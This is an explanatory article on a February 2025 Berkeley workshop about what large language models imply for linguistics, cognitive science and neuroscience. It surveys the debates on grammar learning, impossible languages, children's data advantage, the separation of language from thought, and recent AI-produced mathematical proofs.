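# The Simons Institute Workshop on LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics and Neuroscience (February 2025)

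## The workshop of February 2025 and the questions it posed

"LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience" was a workshop held from 3 to 7 February 2025 at UC Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. It covered large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and what their success implies for the sciences of language, mind and brain. The organisers were Steven Piantadosi and Jitendra Malik of UC Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, Yejin Choi of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Umesh Vazirani, who directs quantum computing research at the Simons Institute. The agenda on IVADO's event page lists twenty-one talks and one panel.

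IVADO, the institute's partner in the event, is a Quebec consortium for research and training in artificial intelligence, led by the Université de Montréal with McGill, Université Laval, Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal as partners. The Simons Institute began a year-long programme on LLMs and transformers (the network design behind most of them) in 2024 and ran the second half with IVADO. IVADO (2024) announced in October that the partnership would support eight to ten researchers and students from Canadian universities as long-term visitors. The programme page for IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* also lists travel grants of 3,000 Canadian dollars per workshop, with priority for doctoral students and early-career researchers. The February meeting was the first of three that spring, followed by *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* from 31 March to 4 April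 and *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* from 14 to 18 April.

Some of these arguments had already been made at the institute in August 2023, when Vazirani ran a week on LLMs there. Bob Carpenter, one of the speakers, wrote it up in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023). He picked out Piantadosi's talk on meaning, which drew on cognitive science and the philosophy of language to explain why ChatGPT is more than a "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a system that strings words together with no grasp of what they mean. The 2025 meeting continued the debate and gave linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists a much larger share of the program.

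### How an LLM works, and why these fields care

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, which software splits into words and pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every word or piece that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the one that actually came next would have received a higher probability.

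The penalty at each point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next piece. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a penalty of 3 bits. The average penalty over the text is the cross-entropy loss. Pre-training, the first stage of training, reduces this loss over billions or trillions of examples.

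Most current models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, information can move between positions in the text, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each position contributes to the others. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the next word is far more likely to be "are" than "is". To get such cases right consistently, a network must carry the information that "keys" is plural past the nearer noun, "cabinet". Programmers don't write in a rule for this, so if the network has anything like one, it developed during training.

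Pre-training produces a system that continues text. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual methods. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a check that the answer is correct.

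No one gives the network a grammar, yet it produces fluent, grammatical prose. This interests linguists because it bears on how much a learner must know in advance to acquire a language. Noam Chomsky's answer to that question has framed the debate since the 1950s. Cognitive scientists want to know which other abilities the network acquires along with language. Neuroscientists have a more practical interest. A transformer represents each word in its context as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a recording from the brain of a person reading the same word is also a list of numbers, so researchers can test whether one predicts the other.

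The organisers wrote that LLMs give linguistics a new way to think about grammar, semantics and concepts, give neuroscience a new kind of computational model, and challenge cognitive science over what the essential elements of human intelligence are. They also conceded that "the remarkable capabilities of LLMs now outstrip our ability to scientifically understand them". This led them to three questions for the week: how the behaviour and internal representations of LLMs compare with those of people processing language, what mechanisms LLMs use to process it, and how scientists can apply LLMs more rigorously in complex fields of research. The organisers took it as a premise that LLMs "profoundly change the landscape" for theories of language, which many linguists would reject.

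### The talks

Piantadosi opened Monday with "Rules vs. Neurons and what may be next". The title refers to one of the oldest divisions in cognitive science, between those who describe the mind as a system that manipulates symbols by explicit rules and those who describe it as a network of simple units without explicit rules. Much of the week concerned learning, where that division is sharpest. That afternoon, Emmanuel Dupoux, of the Laboratoire de Science Cognitive et Psycholinguistique in Paris, spoke on "Learning a language like infants do", presenting results and challenges for AI guided by child development.

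Tuesday came closest to being a linguistics day. Kyle Mahowald of UT Austin gave "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models", which shares its title with an article he wrote with Richard Futrell for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The article drew twenty-five commentaries, some of them hostile. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that the models do not replace linguistic theories but do require rethinking certain approaches. Alex Warstadt of UC San Diego spoke after Mahowald, giving "Why it Matters That Babies and Language Models are the Only Known Language Learners". Two developmental psychologists, Mike Frank of Stanford and Fei Xu of UC Berkeley, spoke on Wednesday. Xu's talk was titled "Knowledge is structured and domain-specific".

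A second set of talks concerned what a fluent system understands. Alane Suhr of UC Berkeley asked "Do LLMs Use Language?", a question that sounds odd until one separates producing sentences from doing things with them, such as informing or requesting. Brenden Lake of New York University spoke on hybrid models that join transformers to Bayesian ones, which weigh explicit hypotheses by their probability, to predict human behaviour more accurately. On Thursday Evelina Fedorenko of MIT and Anya Ivanova of Georgia Tech took up the separation of language from thought, Fedorenko in brains and Ivanova in LLMs. Santosh Vempala, also of Georgia Tech, gave "The Cognitive Boundaries of Language Models: Hallucination and Understanding" on Friday. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as fluently as a true one.)

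This part of the debate was still unresolved a year later, when IVADO held a further workshop, *Cognitive Basis of Reasoning (in Minds and AI)*, in January 2026. Piantadosi spoke again, and one topic was whether "reasoning" is the right word for what AI reasoning models do. Chua (2026), in *Rethinking AI Reasoning through the Lens of Human Cognition*, describes two of the talks. Subbarao Kambhampati questioned whether the intermediate steps a model writes out are real planning steps or only scaffolding that improves accuracy. Taylor Webb reported that his group had found forms of symbolic processing inside transformers that nobody had built into them.

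The remaining theme in 2025 was the internal workings of language models and the brain. Ganguli spoke on "Neuroscience and AI: a symbiosis", Laura Gwilliams of Stanford on "Neural algorithms of human language", and Shailee Jain of UT Austin on "Interpreting LLMs to Interpret the Brain". Raphaël Millière of Macquarie University asked how transformers learn to encode variable bindings, which link a name to a value so that the value can be looked up later. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley described "Building scalable systems for automatically understanding LLMs", and Naomi Saphra of Harvard's Kempner Institute spoke later that morning. Boaz Barak of Harvard gave the only talk with "safety" in its title, on the use of "inference-time compute", the computation a model does while producing an answer. Barak and Steinhardt both returned in April for the safety workshop, where Barak's talk had the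 same title.

### DeepSeek, and AI for science

On Monday, Sasha Rush of Cornell spoke on "How DeepSeek changes the LLM story". DeepSeek's release list (2026) dates the Chinese company's R1 model to 20 January 2025, two weeks before the workshop opened. US stock markets fell sharply on the news that a little-known firm had apparently matched American reasoning models at a fraction of the cost.

The research behind R1 had an obvious interest for the people in the room, whatever Rush chose to say about it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they took a pre-trained model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of worked reasoning. The first version was R1-Zero. For each question the model produced sixteen attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer after. A fixed rule then scored every attempt for a correct answer and for the required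 format, and the training procedure compared each score with those of its siblings:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here *r* is the reward for one attempt and *A* is its "advantage". Suppose that, ignoring format, four of the sixteen attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two other terms in the formula limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

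On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common. Its responses also grew much longer and began to include checks on earlier steps and new attempts using a different method. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at these points. The researchers had not taught any of this directly. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. The researchers trained the released R1 in several more stages, some on human-style examples, partly to make its reasoning readable.

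This is suggestive but limited evidence in the old debate over rules and neurons. Habits that look like deliberate reasoning appeared when a model was rewarded for right answers. But the model had already been trained on a large part of the written web, which contains many examples of people checking their work and changing their minds. The experiment shows that reward can draw out and strengthen such habits, but not that reward alone would create them.

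The other two talks outside the main debates were by James Zou of Stanford, who works on AI for biomedicine, and Andrew White of FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific research. Zou spoke on Wednesday and White in the last slot on Friday. Their talks fit most naturally with the organisers' question about applying LLMs in science. The agenda gives no title for either talk, so this is the least documented part of the workshop, even though the question was one of the organisers' three.

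### A participant's account

Ten days after the workshop closed, Danilo Bzdok, a McGill professor who works across AI and neuroscience, published a short recap. Bzdok attended as scientific co-director for research programmes at IVADO, one of the sponsors, and the recap ends with an invitation to the next two workshops. It is still a useful record of what struck someone who was there.

The first issue Bzdok (2025) raises in *AI Meets Neuroscience* is the gap between the amounts of data that children and models need, which Bzdok calls unresolved. Speakers also debated whether LLMs capture human language meaningfully or only approximate sequences of words. Chomsky's theories came up again, and according to Bzdok the models both reinforced and challenged them, a more balanced view than either camp usually takes.

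Bzdok was more specific about the brain. He saw "intriguing parallels" between some mechanisms in LLMs and the way populations of neurons may process information, and gave the example of positional encoding, which a transformer uses to keep track of where each word stands in the text. Finding where and how particular meanings are represented remained hard, even with recordings taken directly from neurons. Two systems could handle word order in similar ways and still handle meaning quite differently.

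Participants also compared R1 with GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and Bzdok thought it unclear how the money spent on each compared. That September, Elizabeth Gibney reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that training R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Outside estimates put the cost of rival models in the tens of millions. The workshop's comparison is long out of date as a ranking of models, and DeepSeek itself had moved on to its V4 series by April 2026. Bzdok's list ended with safety risks. Some experts suggested that auxiliary AI systems could audit or refine a model's outputs, and there was concern about what LLMs might do when they interact with one another under few constraints.

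Bzdok did not attribute any of these points to a named speaker, so the recap does not show who argued what or how many agreed. The agenda was drawn up in advance and gives no talk titles for Frank, Saphra, Zou or White. It allots an hour on Tuesday afternoon to a panel without naming the panellists or the topic, and Bzdok does not mention the panel. Seven of the fourteen people whom IVADO lists as invited participants have no talk on the schedule, among them the computer scientists Leslie Valiant and Tom Mitchell, and neither the agenda nor the recap shows what they contributed. Most of the speakers have published on the subjects of their talks, but those papers are better evidence of the research they brought to Berkeley than of what the audience heard there.

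## Whether language models learn language, and what that shows about people

Mahowald's talk is the easiest of the week to trace to published research. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) reject both the view that LLMs have nothing to teach linguists and the view that LLMs have made linguistic theory obsolete. For the second view they cite Piantadosi, who argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. They think this view discards decades of real discoveries about how languages work, but they agree with Piantadosi that the models have learned a good deal of grammar from text alone.

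### Learning grammar from strings

The argument they most want to defeat goes back to 1957, when Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. Presumably nobody had ever used either, so Chomsky reasoned that any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English. He had in mind simple models, such as Markov models, which estimate the next word from the last few.

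In their reply to the commentators, Futrell and Mahowald call the modern form of this argument the String Statistics Strawman. It has four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models that learn from surface strings (sequences of words).
3. Since 1957, linguists have known that the statistics of surface strings are not enough to characterise language in the sense of step 1.
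4. Therefore language models do not model language in that sense.

They grant step 1 but reject the move from steps 2 and 3 to step 4. Step 2 describes what a model learns from, and a system that learns from strings may still represent something other than strings. Children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. A system can also be both statistical and hierarchical, as a probabilistic context-free grammar is. Every rule in such a grammar for building a phrase out of smaller phrases has a probability, and the probability of a sentence's tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it.

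This is correct, but it establishes only a possibility. Futrell and Mahowald themselves say that experiments must determine whether a particular model has learned hierarchical structure. "Strawman" is also a little unfair, since some linguists do argue this way. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2026) call LLMs "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of word strings, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures of thought.

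Their other objections, which do not depend on the strawman, concern how much data and energy LLMs need. They mention Google's order for six or seven small nuclear reactors. Futrell and Mahowald answer that many of the models linguists study are small enough to train at home, with about 36 cents of electricity.

### The agreement test

The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on the sentence's length, its plausibility and how common its words are, as well as on its grammar. Checking whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones is therefore not a reliable test of its grammar. For example, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare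 words.

A better test holds everything else constant. The experimenter gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. To choose correctly, a model that only counted word sequences would need sequences of at least five words ("keys to the cabinet are"), and the experimenter can rule out models that count longer sequences by adding words between "keys" and the verb. Since "is" may be more common than "are" overall, the full design compares the two verbs after both "key" and "keys".

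Futrell and Mahowald report 2020 results for GPT-2. After a plural subject, the model always gave the correct verb the higher probability. After a singular subject, it did so in 79% of cases. When the researchers fixed the verb and varied the subject, "is" was always more probable in its correct context, and "are" was in 95% of cases. People get the verb right about 85% of the time. These early figures from a small model don't show what current models can do, but they were already hard to reconcile with the claim that statistical learners cannot handle such dependencies. Dupoux, one of Monday's speakers, co-wrote an often-cited 2016 study that tested neural networks on this pattern.

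English may be an easy case for language models. *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English* (Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson, 2026) describes a test of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model of 2024 reached 57% accuracy, and almost all the others scored below chance. Yet Icelandic children seem to master the pattern from no more than twenty million words. Futrell and Mahowald accept this shortcoming, but think it would be astonishing if general-purpose learners could learn English but could not, even in principle, learn other types of language. This is a fair defence of learnability in principle, but it does not explain why the models failed on a rule to which the Icelandic researchers found no exceptions in a large corpus.

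Stronger evidence comes from experiments that control a model's training data. In one that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on English-like text in which the subject was always right next to its verb. In such text, the verb agrees both with its subject and with the noun just before it, so a model could learn either rule. The researchers then tested the models on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the first rule gives "is" and the second gives "are". The models made the verb agree with the subject. Their training text contained no sentences in which the two rules gave different verbs, so they cannot have been recalling similar examples.

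In *Machine yearning*, Murphy, Morosi and colleagues (2026) deny that LLMs have mastered syntax. They cite an experiment in which LLMs accepted "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical. In an earlier paper, Murphy and others had asked models to pretend that "glart" was both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb for pleasing, and then to judge "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts". Futrell and Mahowald say that even as professional linguists they were unsure how to answer, though Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer with a sensible caveat. Their main reply is that such prompts test whether a model can talk about grammar, which is a different skill from having a grammar. Gary Lupyan, another commentator, gives the example of his five-year-old, who speaks very competently but cannot say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

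That reply works against evidence from prompting, but some of the evidence doesn't come from prompting. In "What do humans need?", "what" is understood as the object of "need". Linguists call this link a filler–gap dependency and call the phrases that block it islands. "The claim that humans need syntax" is an island, so "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" is ungrammatical. The same restriction rules out sentences that look quite different, such as "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need".

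In *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt (2026) argue that people treat filler–gap constructions as one family and that LLMs do not. Howitt and others gave a model extra training on sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model learned the island restriction for that construction but lost it for sentences like "Syntax is easy to ignore". Mahowald and two co-authors have since found internal structure that several filler–gap constructions share, but Lidz and Howitt object that those constructions are very similar on the surface. Futrell and Mahowald concede that what the models learn does not always generalize "as we think humans do".

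### From a working system to a model of the mind

Even a system with perfect grammar might work nothing like a person. In *Are language models models?*, Philip Resnik (2026) thinks LLMs are poor models of human language at all three levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries the procedure out.

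LLMs plainly don't have the same machinery as the brain. They may also use different procedures, since evolution has often solved one problem in several ways. Sharks, for example, find prey by electroreception and dolphins by echolocation. Resnik imagines two aliens who read almost everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their "brain-boxes", and asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms inside. Even with a neat account of the problem LLMs solve, researchers would still need to connect it to real-time processes in the brain.

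Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than that. They rely on what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle: a hard problem imposes many constraints at once, so it has few solutions, and different systems that solve it will tend to resemble each other. Their precedent is vision, where a network that engineers trained to recognise objects developed layers that corresponded to successive stages of visual processing in the primate brain. They answer the comparison with sharks by arguing that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks that were easy to probe.

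They would, though partly by learning how sharks differ from dolphins, which is less than the term "model system" suggests. In *LLMs as a platform for studying constraint interaction*, Wilcox and Newport (2026) add that an LLM learns from about 30 trillion words and a person from roughly 100 million, which they think may make the two problems too different for the principle to apply. Resnik does not object to using LLMs as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is for a reader, and much of the research that Futrell and Mahowald want could be done with LLMs used only as tools.

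### Inductive bias

Many hypotheses fit any finite set of data. Points on a straight line also lie on any number of wavy curves, so a learner that picks the line must have a preference that doesn't come from the data, called an inductive bias. In his theory of Universal Grammar, Chomsky proposed that children have an innate inductive bias that is specific to language and strictly limits which grammars they can consider. If true, this would explain how children learn language from limited evidence and why the world's languages have so much in common.

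Part of its appeal was that learning seemed to require strict limits, since a learner free to consider almost anything was expected to memorise its data and fail on new cases. Deep learning has undermined this assumption. Futrell and Mahowald explain that a network's error on new data first falls as the network gets larger, rises as it becomes able to memorise the training set, then unexpectedly falls again. Very large networks could memorise everything, but they tend towards simple solutions. A soft preference can therefore make learning possible without the hard limits that theorists had thought necessary.

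Universal Grammar may therefore still be true, but learning no longer logically requires it. Ben Ambridge, a child-language researcher who would "uninvent" LLMs if he could, considers them an existence proof that a learner can acquire productive grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. This doesn't show that children learn that way, so Piantadosi's "refute" is too strong. LLMs refute the claim that every learner needs innate grammar, but leave open whether humans have it.

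Heinz and Rawski (2026), in *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, think the contrast between soft and hard bias is confused. They argue that a neural network has plenty of hard constraints: a fixed class of computable hypotheses, a preference that depends on its architecture, and assumptions about how its data were sampled. They consider "domain-general" biases just domain-specific biases of a different sort, and call Futrell and Mahowald's centrism an illusion. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every possible learner has hard limits in this sense, so the term doesn't distinguish one learner from another. The surprising discovery, they say, was that soft preferences matter more than hard limits in large networks.

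They have the better case on the terminology. But a bias helps only if it suits the task, and Heinz and Rawski can fairly ask exactly which bias suits language. So far there are only candidates, such as information locality, a preference for patterns in which words that help predict each other are close together.

### Impossible languages

Researchers can look for these biases by testing what is hard for models to learn. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally well. In 2024 Julie Kallini, with Futrell, Mahowald and two others, tested this claim by training the GPT-2 architecture on English and on altered versions of the same text. In one version, a fixed rule reordered the words of each sentence according to the sentence's length. In another, a new agreement marker had to appear exactly four word-pieces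 from the verb, and no known language has a counting rule like this. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the model consistently learned real English faster.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) read the same results differently. The hardest version to learn was a random shuffle, which has no structure. The length-dependent shuffle amounted to a separate language for every sentence length, so it was bound to be harder. Several other impossible versions were almost as easy to learn as English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every version was harder than English to some degree. Murphy and colleagues add the linguist Tim Hunter's criticism that the experiment compared a counting rule with simple adjacency, when the rule that matters for human language refers to phrases.

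*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv et al., 2025) repeated the comparison across a range of languages and impossible variants of each, with more damaging results. It measured how low perplexity fell and how quickly, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. GPT-2's results for each real language were similar to its results for that language's impossible variants, and it often learned the variants more easily. The gap between English and scrambled English shows that GPT-2 has some bias, as every learner must, but that bias does not separate possible from impossible languages in general, as a humanlike one would.

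There is also some doubt that people have such a boundary. In a 2003 brain-imaging study cited by Futrell and Mahowald, German speakers learned made-up "impossible" rules, such as placing the negative marker after the third morpheme, as accurately as real rules of Italian and Japanese, though their brain activity differed. But these were adults who already had a language. Wilcox and Newport report that children change patterns that violate linguistic universals into more natural ones, and that LLMs appear to prefer natural languages less strongly than people do.

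Kallini and Christopher Potts, two of the original experimenters, now propose a more modest use for the method. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), they suggest training models on matched pairs of languages, identifying which biases explain the results, then changing the design and testing again. They would start with memory, because a transformer has, in effect, perfect recall over long stretches of text, and a weaker memory might make it favour the local patterns that human languages have.

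### The data gap

By Wilcox and Newport's figures, an LLM is trained on about 300,000 times as much language as a person experiences. At ten million words a year, a generous estimate for a child, 30 trillion words would take three million years. The raw count exaggerates the gap somewhat, because web text is repetitive. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *Rich data drive generalization*, mentions a 61-word sentence that occurs more than 60,000 times in a standard training corpus. Removing duplicates would still leave an enormous gap.

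Warstadt, who spoke after Mahowald, is among the researchers who have tried to close the gap by training models on less text. He helps organise the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow fewer than 100 million and fewer than 10 million words of training text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that a model may go through its text ten times and that there is no limit on computation.

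According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which extends the BabyLM approach to more languages, only 39% of the first BabyLM corpora was developmentally plausible, meaning the kind of language a child would hear. The paper also cites evidence that training on speech addressed to children does not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French or German.

The 2025 BabyLM competition ranked systems separately on language tasks and on likeness to people. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model. It learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, and it adjusts which words it hides during training. The method is clever, but children hear words in order. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese, which should help to show how many of the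 earlier findings are specific to English. Wilcox and Newport judge that BabyLM models still fall short of people.

An innate grammar is the obvious candidate for what language models lack, but adding one has not helped much so far. Futrell and Mahowald report that networks with built-in sentence trees learn from somewhat less data but remain far behind children. Bowers and Mitchell report a similar result for a recent attempt to give a model a universal grammar before training. They still conclude that LLMs lack people's innate biases, while Futrell and Mahowald expect better general-purpose learning to close the gap. The experiments so far do not show which view is right.

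### What children bring

Children also get much more than words. Ambridge concedes that LLMs need implausible amounts of input and lack meanings grounded in the world, citing a 2023 article on the data gap by Mike Frank, another workshop speaker. Lampinen points out that text lacks things that help children, such as intonation, gesture and attention shared with an adult. In one of Lampinen's experiments, artificial agents that learned instructions by acting in a three-dimensional world handled new combinations of words much better than agents that learned from flat images of the same scenes. Richer experience may therefore partly make up for the smaller number of words children get.

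Children learn language partly from social information. Alayo Tripp, a linguist at the University of Florida, cites work by Dupoux with Katherine Kinzler and Elizabeth Spelke, which found that children become attuned early to familiar ways of speaking. Tripp suggests that this may guide how they learn words. A corpus of standard written English contains little that could guide a language model in the same way.

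Children also learn in a particular order. Lidz and Howitt report that infants grasp the relation between a verb and its nearby subject and object at 15 to 16 months, a few months before they grasp the longer-distance links in questions. Models of acquisition by Lidz and others explain this order. In these models, a learner who ignores some of the input at first can work out the local relations. The learner then needs those relations to recognise that something is missing from its usual place. An LLM trained on the full complexity of adult text from the start provides no comparable explanation.

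Children sometimes end up with a more regular language than the one they were given, which is the hardest difference between them and LLMs to attribute to data. Wilcox and Newport cite a 2004 study by Jenny Singleton and Newport, in which a learner's American Sign Language became more consistent than the inconsistent signing they learned from. Adult learners often fail to do this, and so do LLMs. Since adults have human brains and years of experience of the world, part of what the models lack may be specific to learning as a child.

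## Whether language models understand, reason and model the world

A system can master grammar and still produce sentences that are false or foolish. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, for example that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, social understanding and the ability to keep track of a situation. Three of the paper's six authors, Mahowald, Ivanova and Fedorenko, spoke at the workshop.

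People easily confuse skill at language with skill at thought, because in daily life fluent sentences come from other people, who can think. Mahowald and colleagues describe two resulting fallacies. The first is assuming that anything good at language is also good at thought, a mistake people made even with Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. The second is assuming that anything bad at thought must also be bad at language, which leads people to dismiss a model's command of grammar because the model lacks common sense.

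### Language and reasoning in the brain

Their argument for keeping the two apart comes from neuroscience. The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. It responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code, listen to music or think about other people's mental states. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect.

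Logic is a harder case, because logical formulas are built up from parts much as sentences are. Kean, Fung and colleagues, including Fedorenko and Piantadosi, tested it in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026). They scanned 29 adults with functional MRI, and at least 17 did each task. They first located each person's language network by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words.

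In one task, participants saw a list such as 5, 7 become 7, 5, 7 and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged easy and hard syllogisms. For example, people who are told that a large block cannot be yellow, and then that the block is large, easily conclude that it isn't yellow. They find it harder to conclude that a yellow block isn't large. The easy and hard syllogisms use much the same sentences, so a difference in brain response should reflect the logic.

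Reading sentences instead of made-up words raised the language network's signal by about 1.55%. Harder syllogisms changed it by −0.04%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Working out a rule, compared with applying a known one, raised it by 0.26%, a small but statistically reliable effect, so the paper's summary that logical reasoning does not engage the network is slightly too strong. Working out rules mainly activated the multiple demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. Hard syllogisms activated still other areas.

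The team also tested two men with severe aphasia, who could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". One worked out 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, in line with healthy people their age. Both scored about two standard deviations above average on a standard test of picture puzzles. Two patients are a small sample, but both should have failed if logical reasoning required grammar. However, both had lost their language as adults, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether people need language to learn to reason.

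### What a system can learn from text

This evidence supports the conclusion that fluent language is not proof of thought, but not that a system trained on language cannot think. The language network is one specialised part of the brain, whereas an LLM is a general-purpose learner that is not confined to the language network's functions. For example, being able to calculate helps an LLM predict the last line of a worked calculation. Mahowald and colleagues accept that LLMs learn non-linguistic abilities from text, and treat how far this can go as an open question.

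Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, are more optimistic about what can be learned from text. They argue that a vocabulary stores abstractions worked out over many generations. Few people could invent number words, but children learn them easily, and people who lack them struggle with exact quantities even in a numerate society. They conclude that a powerful enough learner that has to predict text will acquire "a compressed model of the world".

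They also think language matters more to human thought than Fedorenko and her colleagues allow. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with tasks about other people's beliefs. Some people with aphasia do badly on nonverbal reasoning, or fail to notice that cherries and bricks share a colour. Kean and colleagues answer that strokes often damage neighbouring areas with other functions, so a patient who loses two abilities is less informative than one who loses only one. This is a good answer to the evidence from aphasia, but it does not address the evidence from deaf children.

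The two sides are closer than they look, because language could be important for building an ability but unnecessary for using it later. Lupyan and his co-authors suggest this is true of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. They propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, and predict that those without language would struggle with analogy and theory of mind. Without that comparison, the success of LLMs shows how much a system can learn from text, but not that text is the only way to learn it.

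### Knowledge of the everyday world

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and behave that a system can use to predict and infer. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, built a test of the basic concepts such a model would need. One item has two contexts and two target sentences:

- Context 1: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left."
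- Context 2: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right."
- Target 1: "The piano is right of Ali."
- Target 2: "The piano is left of Ali."

A model should give target 1 a higher probability after context 1 than after context 2. The opposite should hold for target 2. Each target is right in only one context, so giving the more common sentence a higher probability does not help.

The test has 4,374 items in 11 domains, including social relations, materials and quantities. The researchers ran it on 20 models with openly available weights, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Overall, all of the models did worse than people. They did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, such as the one in the piano example. Their accuracy also depended heavily on surface features such as word frequency, which had little or no effect on people's accuracy.

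Those scores are now out of date. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reported later results in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, with two social tasks adapted from EWoK. The six models they tested, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, averaged 81% on physical reasoning and 85% on language. The gap between grammar and world knowledge was small, but the researchers had required a minimum success rate on every task, so their tests could not show where models fail badly. They also did not test the strongest models of 2026.

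### Reasoning after the proofs of 2026

In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues listed formal reasoning among the areas where LLMs often fell short. This is no longer true of mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical method can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard one does. Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

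In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at UT Austin, ironically titled his post on the proof *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had regarded the VP versus VNP problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

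These proofs refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read, since nobody had written the proofs before. They also show that a system that starts out by learning to predict text can carry through long chains of valid reasoning. The warning against inferring thought from fluency still stands, because the evidence here is the mathematics, not the prose. In 2024 the usual complaint was that models wrote well and reasoned badly, but the Unique Games proof is poorly written. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that "it feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

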